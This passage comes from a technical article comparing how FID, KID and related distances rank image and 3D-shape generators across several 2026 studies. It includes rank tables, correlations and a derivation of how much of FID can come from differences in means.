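There are too few pairs for the difference between 3 and 4 to be meaningful, so changing the distance had about as much effect on these samplers as changing the network. The samplers of one model are more alike than competing generators are, which may be why the network mattered less here than in the comparisons with human raters. Seri and colleagues also warn that SeFi-Image works partly in a space built from DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent check for that model.

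In a further experiment, Seri and colleagues ran all three models on COCO with 8 steps, from ordinary noise and from the shifted start, using two numerical methods for taking the steps, which gave four versions of each model. FID and KID ranked the four versions of each model in the same order, but they didn't always agree across models. Scale-RAE from ordinary noise, with the better numerical method, had an FID of 29.43 and a KID of 8.44. SeFi-Image with the shifted start and the same method had an FID of 31.24 and a KID of 7.38. Scale-RAE's FID was therefore 6% lower, while SeFi-Image's KID was 13% lower, which is too large a difference to call a tie. Different architectures can make different kinds of error, while changing one model's settings often makes the same error larger or smaller.

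### Rendered 3D objects

Some researchers use the same distances for 3D models by rendering each object and scoring the pictures. *Octrees as an Explicit 3D Language* (Dan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced OctLLM, a language model that generates 3D shapes, and compared it with other systems on 1,000 toy objects. The paper reported FID and KID on both Inception and DINOv2 features, so readers can compare the two distances on the same features, or the two sets of features with the same distance.

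For shapes generated from an image, all four scores ranked the four systems in the same order. The scores agreed less on the seven systems that generate shapes from text. The table gives each system's rank, where 1 is best.

| System | FID, Inception | KID, Inception | FID, DINOv2 | KID, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OctLLM | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| OctGPT | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
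| ShapeLLM-Omni | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AR3D-R1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| LLaMA-Mesh | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| SAR3D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On Inception features, the two distances rank the systems identically. On DINOv2 features, the only difference is that OctLLM and ShapeLLM-Omni swap places. Switching from Inception to DINOv2 changes the rank of more systems than switching distances does, and OctGPT falls from third to fifth by both distances.

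The swap matters because it involves the system the paper proposes. ShapeLLM-Omni has a better FID on DINOv2 features (169.28 against 175.58) but a worse KID (10.34 against 9.01). With only 1,000 objects, FID also has a large sampling error, so a 4% gap is weak evidence for either system. Dan and colleagues describe the two as comparable on this FID.

### How the comparisons line up

The rank correlations below leave out pairs of scores on different networks, so only the distance changes.

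| Study | What it ranks | Features | Sample | Distances | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bischoff and colleagues | 9 generators | Inception | 40,000 images | FID and sliced Wasserstein | 0.92 |
| Bischoff and colleagues | 9 generators | Inception | 40,000 images | Sliced Wasserstein and unscaled polynomial MMD | 0.72 |
| Kumarasinghe and colleagues | 16 versions of one model | DINOv2 | 8,012 images | KID and sliced Wasserstein | 0.98 |
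| Seri and colleagues | 9 model and sampler combinations, COCO | Inception | 5,000 images | FID and KID | 0.93 |
| Seri and colleagues | The same combinations, anime | Inception | 5,000 images | FID and KID | 0.92 |
| Seri and colleagues | The same combinations, WikiArt | Inception | 5,000 images | FID and KID | 1.00 |
| Dan and colleagues | 7 text-to-3D systems | Inception | 1,000 objects | FID and KID | 1.00 |
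| Dan and colleagues | 7 text-to-3D systems | DINOv2 | 1,000 objects | FID and KID | 0.96 |

The distances did not agree more closely in comparisons with larger samples. The two perfect correlations come from some of the smallest samples, and both comparisons cover a wide range of scores. On WikiArt, FID runs from 32 to 79. On anime, seven of the nine combinations have FIDs between 62 and 88, and most of the reversals are among those seven.

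Two distances can also correlate highly and still have different winners, and the winner is often what a paper reports. The distances have different winners among Bischoff and colleagues' generators, the skin-lesion versions and the anime combinations. On anime, Scale-RAE with the retrieval method has the best FID, at 49.84, while SVG-T2I with the same method has the best KID, at 38.80.

### Why the orders usually match

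KID puts an upper limit on how much of an FID can come from the difference in means. KID is the sum of three terms that are all at least zero, so the first one, (3/d) × ‖difference in means‖², can't be larger than KID itself. With 2,048 features, the squared distance between the means, which is their contribution to FID, is therefore at most 683 times KID. For example, the released sampler of Scale-RAE has a KID of 0.00777 on COCO, so the means contribute at most 5.3 of its FID of 29.51, or 18%.

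In the scores of Seri and colleagues, the limit is 7% to 22% on COCO, 22% to 38% on WikiArt, and 49% to 58% on anime. Anime drawings are far from what a general text-to-image model usually produces, so it makes sense that the whole cloud of features is shifted.

On WikiArt the limit rises almost steadily with FID, from 22% for the best combination to 37% for the worst. It also rises almost steadily for the seven text-to-3D systems on Inception features, from about 8% for TRELLIS to 35% for SAR3D. A generator with a worse FID thus tends to have a larger gap in means, and KID rises even faster than FID. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found the same pattern in music collections, where the two kinds of error grew together. Part of the increase comes from sampling error, which adds a similar amount to every FID and so makes up a larger share of small scores.

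*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, the 2026 paper whose experiments with sampling steps the first section described, supports the same explanation. It splits FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. On COCO, a single direction accounted for 24% of the distance, mostly through a shift of the mean, a kind of error that moves FID and KID together.

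The retrieval method of Seri and colleagues probably works through such a shift. The collection it searches has to match the images used for scoring. On COCO prompts, Scale-RAE had an FID of 21.06 when the program retrieved COCO photographs and 68.98 when it retrieved anime. Seri and colleagues say that the method moves images towards the style of the collection and does not improve them in general. A change of style affects nearly every image in the set, so we should expect the average features to differ.

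The same reasoning applies when more sampling steps improve individual pictures and still worsen FID. When SeFi-Image went from 8 to 50 steps on COCO, its FID rose from 35.32 to 37.32 and its KID from 10.14 to 12.02. Its *precision*, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, improved from 0.716 to 0.768, while its *recall*, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, fell from 0.475 to 0.414. By the limit above, the means can account for at most 6.9 points of the FID at 8 steps and 8.2 at 50. If both limits are close to the true values, the means account for about 1.3 points of the 2.0-point rise in FID, which would explain why KID rose too. For Scale-RAE and SVG-T2I, both distances improved slightly over the same range of steps.
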